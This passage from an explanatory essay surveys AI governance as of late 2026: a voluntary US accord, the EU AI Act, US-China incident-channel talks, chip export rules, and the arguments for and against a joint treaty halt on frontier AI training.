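No government has adopted anything close to either plan. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and does not limit training or research.

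European Union law goes further. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the treaty's cap, poses a systemic risk. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, test models, fine companies and order them to withdraw a model from the European market. These powers would not stop an American or Chinese company from training a model at home.

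The United States and China have mainly agreed to talk. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported in September that the two countries had agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about dangerous incidents. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the two sides expect to compare how they test models before release.

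According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, both governments would still have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to tell each other about. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought even these limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked that AI always remain under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Trump told the other leaders there that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it. Unless he changes his mind, the treaty has almost no chance while he is president.

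Trump and Xi did reach an understanding about weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview, he spoke only of not launching a "major military operation" without a human. The second version is much narrower and would leave room for autonomous weapons in smaller actions.

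Governments have done the most about chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule on foreign data centres that rent computing to Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if a data centre will provide such a company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 counts as 15,824 units, so the limit is

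12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s.

That many chips could reach the treaty's cap in about 15 days. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that linked data centres count as one, and that a supplier must assume the worst if a data centre's operator will not disclose enough about its customers.

These checks are a small version of the monitoring a treaty would need, and a government can impose them quickly. But they are meant to keep the United States ahead, and they may make a later treaty harder to enforce. Bessent said China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was still allowed to buy while it tried to build its own supply, though he thought China was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, the rest of the world will have much less control over how many chips it has.

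China also has a chokepoint, its supply of gallium, germanium and antimony. It had suspended a ban on exporting them to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Each country was therefore using its control of supplies against the other while companies in both kept developing AI.

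### The case against a halt

Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their proposal. People would lose whatever good more capable AI could have done, companies and investors would lose money, inspections might leak secrets, and the United States would give up its lead. The narrow systems the treaty allows might still produce new medicines, but nobody can say what general-purpose models would have added over several decades.

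Whether the treaty is worthwhile depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. Someone who agrees with Lee that AI is unlikely to overpower humanity would be giving up a great deal to prevent something they do not expect to happen.

The treaty would also concentrate power. Two governments would control its council, approve training runs and track researchers. An authoritarian government could use the same records to watch its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that a superintelligence under human control might give one to ten people far more power than the treaty would give these governments. This is a good reply if superintelligence is coming soon, but weaker if it is far off, because people would live under surveillance for decades to avoid a danger that might never have arrived.

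Countries that ignored the treaty could catch up with those that kept it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. These estimates are a strong argument against one country halting alone and a fairly good one for a joint halt, provided the coalition is willing to enforce it.

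A joint halt could also end badly. The treaty leaves most chips running, so a government that withdrew could start a huge training run within days. Those chips would also be the "dry tinder" that worries Karnofsky. Destroying the chips and the factories would give other countries perhaps a decade or more to respond, but people would lose the AI services the treaty is meant to preserve.

### Who could stop AI development, and who would

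Humanity has the power to stop AI development, but each company or government can do only part of what is needed. TSMC and ASML could stop the supply of new chips, but existing chips would keep working for years. A company can pause its own training, as OpenAI did for 11 days, while its competitors carry on. The United States could stop every American company, but Scher and colleagues estimate that it would then lose its lead in six months.

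The governments of the United States and China, acting together, are probably the smallest group that could stop frontier AI development for long. They would have to agree that advanced AI was a greater danger than losing to each other, let inspectors into their most secret data centres, and keep this up for longer than most leaders stay in office. By November 2026 they had agreed to warn each other about accidents.
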